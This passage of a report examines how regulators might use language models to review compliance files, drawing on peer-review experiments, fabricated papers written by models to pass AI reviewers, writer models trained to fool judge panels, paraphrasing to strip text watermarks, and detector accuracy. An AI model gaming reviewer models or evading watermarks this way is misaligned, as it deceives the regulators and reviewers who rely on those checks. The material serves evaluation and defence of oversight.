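Regulators could also rotate reviewer models, or require several to agree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work which found that combining several scoring models reduces this kind of gaming but does not eliminate it. Zhou's results are more discouraging. After the model had trained on its own verdicts, a panel of judges from three developers unanimously accepted 55% of its wrong answers, up from 44% before. When Zhou trained a writer against the panel, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that had played no part in the training was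 also fooled more often, accepting 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. Keeping the reviewer model's identity secret may therefore protect regulators less than they hope.

Zhou got much better results by instructing the judge to write down its own answer before considering the one under review. The judge's acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to about 1%. This only works if the judge can find the answer itself. A reviewer model could calculate a drug batch's theoretical yield from the recorded weights and compare it with the figure in the file, but it couldn't determine whether anyone restored a database in August.

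A held-out check is a test that played no part in choosing the document. Hu and Tang showed why it matters by having Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep each version that scored better on a small set of questions. When the models reused the same 16 questions, the final score overstated their true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, it overstated it by 1 to 5. Comparing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions gave estimates of the improvement that were right on average, though any single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

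In compliance, the fresh questions could be ones the company has never seen, ideally with answers that depend on evidence outside the document. If a regulator asks every applicant the same question, companies will soon learn it and write documents that answer it.

These defences all depend to some degree on secrecy. In their study of company filings, Cao and colleagues argue that people will try to manipulate an algorithm's inputs whenever they can at least partly observe or work out its rules. But regulated companies have a right to know the rules. Marino and colleagues note that compliance assessments need clear and specific guidelines, and that the AI Act arguably lacks them so far. Secret requirements would hurt honest companies most, because those companies would fail for omissions they would gladly have fixed.

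The conflict is smaller if the regulator publishes every requirement and keeps only its checking methods secret. Tax authorities do something similar, since the tax code is public but the formula for choosing which returns to audit usually isn't. Secrecy seems fair when a hidden check leads to another question or an inspection. It is much harder to defend when the check leads directly to a refusal, because the company needs the reasons to correct the fault or appeal. Each set of reasons also reveals a little about how the reviewer works, and a consultant with enough clients could piece together much of its methods.

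## What does scientific peer review show about models on both sides?

Language models now write much of the text in both scientific papers and their peer reviews. Compliance files are mostly confidential, but some machine learning conferences publish their submissions and reviews, and several have run experiments on their review process. Peer review therefore offers evidence that no regulator has yet published about machine-written documents and machine-written reviews.

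### How many reviews do models write?

ICLR puts its papers and reviews online. Bradley Emi of Pangram, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, ran that software on the reviews for the 2026 conference. The software classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). An earlier estimate, made with a different method, was that 10.6% of ICLR 2024 reviewers used models to help draft reviews.

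As a check, Emi ran the software on reviews from ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about 1 in 1,000 lightly edited, so false alarms can't explain much of the 21%. The company profits from concern about AI text, though, and the check can't show how the software labels a review when the reviewer reads the paper, notes some objections and has a model write them up.

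Emi suspects that many reviewers let models judge the papers as well as write the reviews, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. The scores may also be higher because reviewers who put in little effort both use models and score generously.

An experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. The organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a rule that banned language models or to one that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found that the choice of rule made almost no difference to acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) or average scores (3.31 and 3.32).

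However, many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted using one in a way it forbade. Pangram's software classed 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the looser rule. By that measure, the two groups differed by only 15 percentage points, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when a model does the judging. Still, the scores did not change at all, which fits the low-effort explanation slightly better than it fits Emi's.

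Authors use models too. Emi found that 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions were more than half AI text. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, reported in June 2026 that Pangram's software detected AI text in every part of 273 of the 969 papers submitted to the conference's track for opinion pieces.

### A conference written and reviewed by AI

In October 2025, a group based mainly at Stanford University held Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems were the main authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three models scored each complete paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the models' reviews. The organisers then accepted 48.

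| Reviewer model | Average score for all papers | Average gap from the human expert's score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three models had the same instructions, which the organisers had refined using real ICLR papers and their human scores. Gemini was still far more generous than the others. It called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the authors had reported only the good results. On AIReg-Bench, the same version of Gemini was slightly strict, so a regulator can't assume that a model will be strict with one kind of document because it is strict with another.

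The models also found real faults. All three noticed that one paper's abstract contradicted its contents, and one model spotted a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A reader can find such faults from the document alone. The conference can't show how many good papers the models rejected, because the human experts read only papers that the models had scored highly.

The organisers also used software to search the web for every reference. Of the 253 papers, 142 had at least one reference that the software could not find. Some of those references may exist, but the authors complained that their models invented many.

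### When the results are invented

In October 2026, Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, searched submissions to ICLR 2027 for signs of missing results. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 papers with placeholders or gaps. One has tables with notes such as "All values are simulated placeholder results". Shah does not claim that AI wrote these papers or that their authors meant to deceive anyone. But without those notes, the tables would have looked like real results, and a reviewer would have been in the same position as an auditor reading the payroll company's August log entry.

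In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine learning papers around invented results, without running any experiments, and had three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, review them. They used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set two pass marks. The stricter one was meant to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. Papers scoring above the lower one had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers.

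The team produced six groups of fabricated papers. Depending on the group, 32% to 67% met the stricter threshold and 49% to 82% met the lower one, so the fabricated papers did at least as well as real submissions normally do.

The reviewers sometimes flagged integrity concerns in a paper and passed it anyway. o3 flagged 26% to 51% of papers, depending on the group, and passed 26% to 52% of those it flagged. o4-mini passed flagged papers at an even higher rate, including all of them in three groups, but it flagged so few that its percentages are based on a handful of cases.

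Jiang and colleagues tried two defences on a mixture of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. First, they told the reviewers to look for fabricated or unsupported content as part of the review. The share of papers that drew at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share that passed the stricter mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures apparently combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra passes may have been correct. o3 correctly classified papers as real or fabricated 67% of the time, while the other two models did no better than guessing.

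In the second defence, the models judged only whether the paper was fabricated, without reviewing it. o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones. The accuracy of the three models ranged from 45% to 57%.

These 2025 models had no way to run code or check data. Jiang and colleagues did not give the fabricated papers to human reviewers, who might have passed many of them too. They also did not test direct manipulation, such as the instructions to AI reviewers that people found hidden in scientific manuscripts in 2025.

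### Better reviews with a model's help

At ICLR 2025, a model gave feedback on the reviews instead of the papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly divided the submissions into three equal groups, with feedback planned for none, half or all of each paper's reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It suggested changes privately to the reviewer, who could ignore them.

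Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The team had picked these 100 from reviews in which the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions, so the 89% doesn't apply to every review that received feedback.

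The acceptance rate was 32.3% in the feedback group and 30.8% in the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial shows that a model can make reviews clearer, but it did not test whether the reviewers found more faults. Clearer reviews would still be useful in compliance, because a company can correct a deficiency more easily when the reviewer describes it specifically.

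AAAI-26, a major AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built the system and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It examined each paper in stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft before finishing. It produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 a paper. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

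The conference received 5,834 responses to a survey about the AI and human reviews. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful advice. Among the reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said that it had changed their view of the paper.

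The comparison with human reviews has a weakness. Authors supplied about two-thirds of the ratings of human reviews but less than a third of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors may resent a human review that gives their paper a low score, and the AI reviews gave no scores. The AI reviews' lead was indeed larger among authors than among committee members.

Biswas and colleagues therefore provide better evidence by testing with planted errors. One model inserted 783 errors into published papers, and another judged whether each review had identified the error. The full system found 64% of the errors, while a model given a single simple prompt found 43%. The full system found 76% of the errors in technical correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. No human reviewers took the same test, but they may also miss many planted errors. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment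 at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted.

More recent models do better still. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts, covering 124 draft papers. GPT-5.5 judged the reviews without being told their source and preferred the AI ones on every criterion. The AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human ones. Former journal editors who judged a sample blind also preferred the AI reviews, which suggests that GPT-5.5 was not simply favouring machine-written text.

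This result is consistent with *BadScientist*, because a model can criticise a paper's contents better than a well-paid expert and still be unable to tell whether the experiment took place.

Feedback can also lead authors to do more work before they submit. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that 31% of responding ICML authors with experimental results ran new experiments because of the tool's comments. Among those with theoretical results, 35.4% said it found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Some of the people behind the announcement work for Google, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond. The equivalent for the payroll company would be to test restoring its document store after a reviewer model points out that nobody has done so.

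### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has chosen to test authors as well as papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee worries about a flood of submissions and about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

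Authors and reviewers may both use language models for the 2027 STOC conference. The *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions and requires authors to be human, give their names and make their papers public. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author appears and explains the main ideas. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

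The limit of five has not stopped the growth in submissions. In November 2026, the public list on STOC's website contained 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. The number might have been higher without the new rules. The conference will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos help.

A recorded talk is also easier to pass than an interview, because an author can rehearse a model-written script until it sounds natural. The video makes more sense for theoretical work than for experiments. Reviewers can check a proof from the paper itself, so the main thing they can't see is whether the authors understand it. For an experimental paper, the video still wouldn't show them whether anyone had run the experiment.

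Some evidence suggests that authors' expertise matters. According to ICLR, about 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author on the reviewing committee. The conference accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of other papers.

### What carries over to compliance?

Compliance review has almost the same difficulty with invented results. It could also adopt a video requirement. The owner of Purolea, for example, could not have explained how the company validated its manufacturing process. But the person who made up the August log entry could probably describe a backup restore well.

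Regulators have much stronger powers than conferences. They can inspect a site, demand the original records and punish false statements, while a journal can do little more than ask for data and retract a paper. ICML did punish reviewers who had agreed not to use models and then used them. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of these reviewers. It could do this only because those reviewers also had papers under review. For the other 108, it could do little beyond deleting their reviews and, in the worst cases, removing them as reviewers.

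Legal powers help only if regulators use them. Model reviewers improve oversight if they shorten the reading and the agency uses the time saved for inspections. But an agency that cuts inspections because the reviews look thorough gives up its main advantage over a journal.

Compliance criteria are also more explicit than conference criteria. Conference reviewers have to judge whether a paper is new and important, and the most common complaint in the AAAI-26 survey was that the AI reviews did this badly. Compliance reviewers more often check whether a signed test report exists and covers the right version of the product. That should suit a model better, but explicit criteria are easier to game.

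Most compliance files are private, so outsiders can't search them the way Shah searched the ICLR papers. People outside Delve noticed the same sentence in 493 audit reports only after a leak. A regulator that holds thousands of files could run both kinds of search without a language model.

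## Can reviewers detect machine-written documents, and would it help?

A regulator who can't tell whether a log entry is true might at least want to know whether a machine wrote it. Detection software now works quite well on ordinary prose, and since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to mark the text their systems generate. Both methods work less well on the kind of text found in compliance files, and even a perfect detector would reveal little about whether a company had complied.

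### Three ways to recognise machine-written text

The oldest method measures a text's perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts it, and treats a low score as a sign of machine writing. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, describe a refinement called DetectGPT. It relies on the fact that models tend to produce wording near a peak of probability, so small changes usually make a machine-written passage less probable.

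How predictable a compliance document's text is tells a reviewer little about who wrote it. Empty assurances are predictable whoever writes them, and a detailed log entry is unpredictable even if a model copied the figures from an engineer's notes.

The second method is to train a classifier. The developer collects texts that people wrote, has language models write similar ones, and trains a neural network to tell the two groups apart. The developer then runs the classifier on other human-written texts and sets its threshold so that it flags very few of them. Pangram and GPTZero, the best-known commercial detectors, work this way.

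The third method, watermarking, needs the cooperation of the company that runs the model. *WaterJudge* (2024) explains a well-known version. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The lists change at every step, so a reader notices nothing. Someone who knows how the software makes the lists can recreate them and count the green tokens in a finished text. The test is

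z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In a text without a watermark, about γT tokens will be green by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. If half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and 240 of 400 tokens are green, then z = (240 − 200)/√(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40/10 = 4.

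In theory, only about 1 in 30,000 unmarked texts would score 4 or more. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the formula is an approximation that produces more false alarms than expected.

A watermark is much harder to detect in a short text. If 60% of the tokens are green in a text of only 100 tokens, z is 2, and about 1 in 44 unmarked texts would score that high. Editing also makes detection harder. If someone replaces half of the 400 tokens with their own words, the expected number of green tokens falls to 220 and z falls to 2. It may fall further, because changing one token also changes the lists for the next.

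Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a different version of watermarking, based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several words would work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", a model normally picks one using a random number. Anthropic's watermark calculates that number from a secret key and the preceding words. Anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

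Watermarking only works where the model has a choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". A restoration log consists mostly of dates, names and row counts, so it would carry very little watermark even if Claude had written it up. A long passage of empty assurance text would carry much more, because almost any wording would do.

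Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but rewriting every word will. Sadasivan and colleagues had other models paraphrase watermarked news articles repeatedly, which cut the detection rate for a green-list watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%. They used small, old models and a different kind of watermark from Claude's, so the exact figures may not apply to Claude's.

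### How often are detectors wrong?

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) report the most informative independent test in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points and then wrote a new abstract from those points, much as an author model might write up an engineer's notes.

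In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, the detector Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 original abstracts as machine-written. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5, but 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the test. It also missed a larger share of rewrites in the health sciences (45.2%) than in the social sciences (26.5%). The test did not include Claude or Gemini, and Pangram has since retired the version tested.

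They also trained their own detectors to test how well screening works on new models. A detector trained on a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of the rewrites by its next one. But it caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, the two models whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'. Training a detector on every model helped but had a drawback.

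| Detector | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% | 79.8% |
| One detector trained on all 23 models | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| 23 detectors, one for each model | 11.9% | 1.4% |

If a regulator received 10,000 human-written files, the 23 detectors together would wrongly flag about 1,190 of them. Pangram would wrongly flag about two, assuming its error rate was the same for compliance files as for abstracts.

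Newer versions of Pangram also rarely flag human writing as machine-written. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 control web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), and Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written documents in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). However, Pangram 4 caught only about 71% of the non-English machine-written text in the first study. According to *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram's own evaluation gives a detection rate above 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.004%. The independent tests support the false alarm rate much better than the detection rate.

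GPTZero also did well in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), where neither it nor Pangram flagged any of 200 human-written texts, though 200 texts are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first of seven detectors and GPTZero second. The two detectors often disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classed 108 of 500 articles as human-written, although Pangram had labelled all 500 as AI-generated. Nobody had independently established who wrote the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

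General-purpose models can now identify who wrote a piece of prose about as well as a dedicated detector. In *Frontier models need only one text*, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon did so with 98% to 99% accuracy, compared with 98% for Pangram 4.1. A regulator with a good reviewer model may therefore be able to use it as a detector too.

Detectors still have a bad reputation from 2023, when seven of them wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts that using AI to improve the essays lowered the rate to 11.6%. These results are a good reason to distrust old detectors but weak evidence about the best current ones.

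### Formulaic prose and mixed drafting

Developers have mostly built and tested detectors on ordinary prose. *SnapJudge* makes this point about mathematical papers, and it applies equally to a safety analysis full of tables. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that some detectors often wrongly flag human-written text that has a formulaic structure.

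*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports the test closest to compliance prose, which used contract provisions from US securities filings. Two older statistical detectors classified 92% and 95% of the texts correctly, and the study's own detector, DivEye, classified 99.5%. These results are encouraging, but overall accuracy doesn't show how many human-written provisions the detectors wrongly flagged, and DivEye was trained on part of the same collection. A regulator could also train a detector on its own documents, because its archives contain thousands of files from before ChatGPT, and current models could rewrite those files to provide the machine-written examples.

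Mixed drafting is harder to detect. An engineer may write notes, a model may turn them into prose, and a manager and a consultant may edit the result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI". Pangram's false alarms rose sharply when "mixed" also counted as AI use. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted its less confident verdicts.

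Ordinary editing can shift the scores too. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic manuscripts before and after professional editing, using 13 detectors. Some detectors gave the edited versions lower AI scores and others gave them higher ones, although the author and the content were the same.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as AI-edited text. *Frontier models need only one text* treats any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even in a collection where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram uses a different definition, so the study did not score Pangram on human ideas in AI prose, which is probably the most common combination in compliance files.

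The same study more usefully distinguishes who wrote the prose from who had the ideas. Suppose one engineer works out why a reactor's cooling is adequate and has a model write up the notes. Another asks a model for the whole argument and rewrites it in their own words. A detector based only on prose would flag the first engineer's document and pass the second's. But the second engineer may not understand the plant, which is what Guerra and Khlaaf worry about. The three frontier models identified the source of the ideas with 89% to 90% accuracy. If that accuracy holds for safety analyses, it would help a regulator decide whom to question.

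### Is there a limit to detection?

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on the performance of every detector, measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human-written one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

The limit depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine text. Any yes-or-no test flags some share of the machine-written texts and some share of the human-written ones, and TV is the largest difference between those shares that any test could achieve. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. The limit is

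AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The formula follows almost directly from the definition of total variation distance (TV). A detector that wrongly flags a share x of human texts can catch at most a share x + TV of machine texts, capped at 1. AUROC is the average share caught as x goes from 0 to 1, so averaging this maximum gives the formula.

If TV is 0.3, AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045, or 0.755. A regulator would probably find it more telling that, with the same TV, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written files can catch at most 31% of machine-written ones. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models became better at imitating people.

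*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that detection gets easier with more text. However small the difference between human and machine writing, the total variation distance (TV) between them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. Suppose the best test of a single sentence flags 65% of machine-written sentences and 35% of human-written ones, so TV is 0.3. If the detector tests 25 independent sentences from the same source and goes with the majority result, it catches 94% of machine writers and wrongly flags 6% of human ones. Sentences in a real document are not independent, and several people and models may have contributed, so the improvement in practice will be smaller.

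The 2026 results suggest that detectors are still far from the limit. A detector trained only on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97.4% of them while wrongly flagging about 1% of human abstracts, so TV for those texts must be at least about 0.96. Pangram's many misses were therefore avoidable, probably because it had not adapted to the new model. However, a company could make detection harder by training a model to imitate its own engineers' old reports.

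### What the EU requires AI companies to mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and the Polish magazine iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that day that the rules had taken effect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

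Another law firm, Paul Weiss, explains that under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, companies need not mark the output of tools that only check spelling and grammar or convert formats. Source code, very short outputs such as data labels, and messages between machines are also exempt. The last exemption covers content that people are not meant to interpret or act on. People are meant to interpret and act on a compliance document, so the exemption would not cover one even if a company's author model sent it directly to a regulator's reviewer model.

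The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which around 190 organisations have signed, sets out how to comply. It exempts text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) from watermarking, and every entry quoted from the payroll company's log is shorter than that. Longer plain text needs only a watermark, but files in formats that can carry metadata also need a digitally signed label.

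Regulators get free access to the detectors. At first they may need a different one for each AI company, but Paul Weiss says the companies must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarks for models going back to Claude Opus 3 and says regulators can apply to use the company's detector. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in an October update that the company would extend its marking to text in the EU.

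A watermark shows that a model probably processed the text, but it can't distinguish writing from heavy editing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by a person could get an AI signature if Claude only translates it. The same would happen to a technical file that a Polish manufacturer wrote itself and had Claude translate into English. A missing watermark proves even less, because the company may have paraphrased the text or used a model that doesn't add one.

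These duties fall mainly on AI companies. Under Article 50(4), a business that uses AI must label AI-generated text only if it publishes the text to inform the public about matters of public interest. Even then, the duty doesn't apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A file sent privately to a regulator would not normally count as published, so the applicant seems to have no duty under Article 50 to disclose that a model drafted it.

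That leaves voluntary disclosure, which can give a regulator information that no detector can, such as which sections a model wrote and who checked them. But the newspaper study found that disclosure was rare, and Nakajima and Mizuno note that model use in science appears to have spread faster than its disclosure. Companies will be especially reluctant to disclose if they expect regulators to hold it against them.

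### What would a positive result mean?

*Who Wrote This?* describes an instructor whose detector reports "98% AI-generated". That figure might be the chance that AI wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks machine-written. A regulator needs to know which of these a detector measures before acting on its score.

Suppose the regulator has a perfect detector and oversees 1,000 firms, of which 800 comply. The table compares a time when few firms draft with models and a time when nearly all do. The numbers are made up.

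| | Few firms use models | Nearly all firms use models |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant firms with machine-written files | 80 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Non-compliant firms with machine-written files | 100 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Chance that a firm with a machine-written file complies | 44% | 79% |

Without reading anything, the regulator would put the chance of compliance at 80%. A machine-written file is a serious warning in the first case but changes that estimate almost not at all in the second. The 90 firms with human-written files have a somewhat higher compliance rate, 89%, but this advantage would probably disappear once firms learned that regulators preferred such files. Firms with nothing to report would then have the most reason to disguise machine-written files as human-written.

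People can also write false files without a language model. Someone at the payroll company made up the August restore, and experienced engineers produced the Nimrod safety case long before language models existed. It therefore makes sense that the MHRA asks whether companies have verified their replies, whoever or whatever drafted them.

### Where detection is useful

Detection is more useful for studying large numbers of documents than for judging one. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints filed in US federal courts for even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that models overuse. It found a net increase of 9.8% in complaints with these features after language models became available, and of 13.9% among those not written on a standard form. It did not try to prove that any particular person had used AI.

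A regulator could estimate its own share of machine-written files in a similar way, correcting for the detector's mistakes:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

If a detector flags 30% of all files, wrongly flags 1% of human-written files and catches 90% of machine-written ones, then about 33% of the files are machine-written. If it catches only 50% of machine-written files, the share is about 59%. The estimate therefore depends on how accurately the regulator knows its detector's catch rate for current models, but even a rough figure could help the regulator plan for a surge in submissions.

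Detection could also help find copied work. A plain text search is enough when hundreds of reports contain the same sentence, as Delve's did, but it can miss copies that a model has reworded. If one audit firm's reports suddenly all looked machine-written, the regulator would have a reason to compare them and ask for the firm's working papers. The change wouldn't prove anything by itself, because honest auditors use models too.

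Detection is most justified when someone has promised that a person will do the work. If a regulator pays an outside expert for a personal assessment, signs that a model wrote it are evidence that the expert broke that promise. The best detectors raise few enough false alarms to make such checks practical. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS rejected 178 papers from its position paper track without review after screening them with Pangram. At the false alarm rate they measured on abstracts, Pangram would have wrongly flagged fewer than one of the track's 969 papers on average, even if people had written all of them.

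Many organisations would rather let their experts use a model to polish reviews they have written themselves. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes that such a rule can't be enforced with current detectors. An expert who submits a machine-written review can claim to have written the first draft.

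## Which checks make the review of machine-written documents worth having?

A regulator who knows that a model wrote a file still has to find out whether the file is true. Some checks are better ways of reading the text, and others look at the system or the people responsible. The table shows how each could help in reviewing the payroll company's backup file.

| Check | What it can catch in the backup file | Main cost |
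|---|---|---|
| Structured reading | The vague fourth-quarter entry | Writing rules and keeping them up to date |
| Adversarial reading | The change of software in June, which made the May test irrelevant | Expert time to sort good objections from bad |
| Seeded faults | Nothing directly, but they show how much the reviewer misses | Planting realistic faults |
| Access to the system | The invented August restore | Access rights, staff and travel |
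| Personal responsibility | Nothing directly, but it gives people a reason not to invent a restore | Signers' time and legal risk |

### Turning a policy into rules

A reviewer model that gives a file a single mark has to interpret the policy, find the facts and reach a verdict all at once. If the mark is wrong, it's hard to tell which step failed. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) separates these steps. Its software first uses a language model to turn a company's policy into logical rules, with a true-or-false question for each fact a rule needs. During a review, the model only answers these questions and quotes the passages it relied on. An ordinary program called a solver then applies the rules and reaches the verdict.

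The payroll company's policy might become a rule that an entry fails if it lacks a date, the backup used, a row count or a tester's name. The model would answer four questions about each entry, such as "Does the entry give the date of the restore?" The fourth-quarter entry has no date, so it fails however well it reads. If the compliance manager objects, the model might change an answer, but the rule stays the same. The August entry passes even though someone invented it, because it includes all four facts.

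Malik and colleagues tested the software on non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which companies promise to keep each other's information secret. They used 95 guidelines from one company and five real contracts, which gave 475 decisions for the company's legal team to verify. The table shows averages for the five contracts.

| Method | Accuracy | Violations caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
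| Always answering "compliant" | 86.5% | 0% | – |
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 75.8% | 68% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 inside PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 81% | 68% |

The biggest improvement was fewer false alarms. Without the rules, more than two-thirds of GPT-4.1's flags were wrong, and a lawyer would soon stop reading them. The verdicts were also more stable over ten identical runs, with PolicyGuard right every time on 92.1% of decisions, compared with 69.1% for GPT-4.1 alone.

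Adding the clarified rule to the prompt, without the solver, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. That is about half of the gain, so a company could get much of the benefit by writing clearer policies. Better models also narrow the gap. On a smaller set of decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 with the original policy was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 87.1% for PolicyGuard with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The case for explicit rules therefore depends more and more on people being able to inspect and correct them.

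Someone has to do that inspecting, and these results come from one company's policies. PolicyGuard also doesn't link facts across a document. If the backup file included a notice that the company had switched off server R2 in July, the August restore to R2 could still pass every check unless someone had thought to add a rule comparing the notice with the restore.

### Tracing where a statement came from

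Another kind of structured reading checks the origin of each statement. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes a design in which software rejects any model-written claim that doesn't cite the identifier of a stored piece of evidence. A reader can open the evidence cited for each accepted claim. This would help against invented references like those in the reply to the MHRA. It would also have made the Idaho draft's invented leakage figure easier to catch, because a reader could have opened the cited passage and found a different number.

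In the backup file, the claim about the third quarter would link accurately to the August entry, but the entry would still be false. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, makes the related point that showing one text came from another doesn't show that the conversion was correct or that the source supports the claim.

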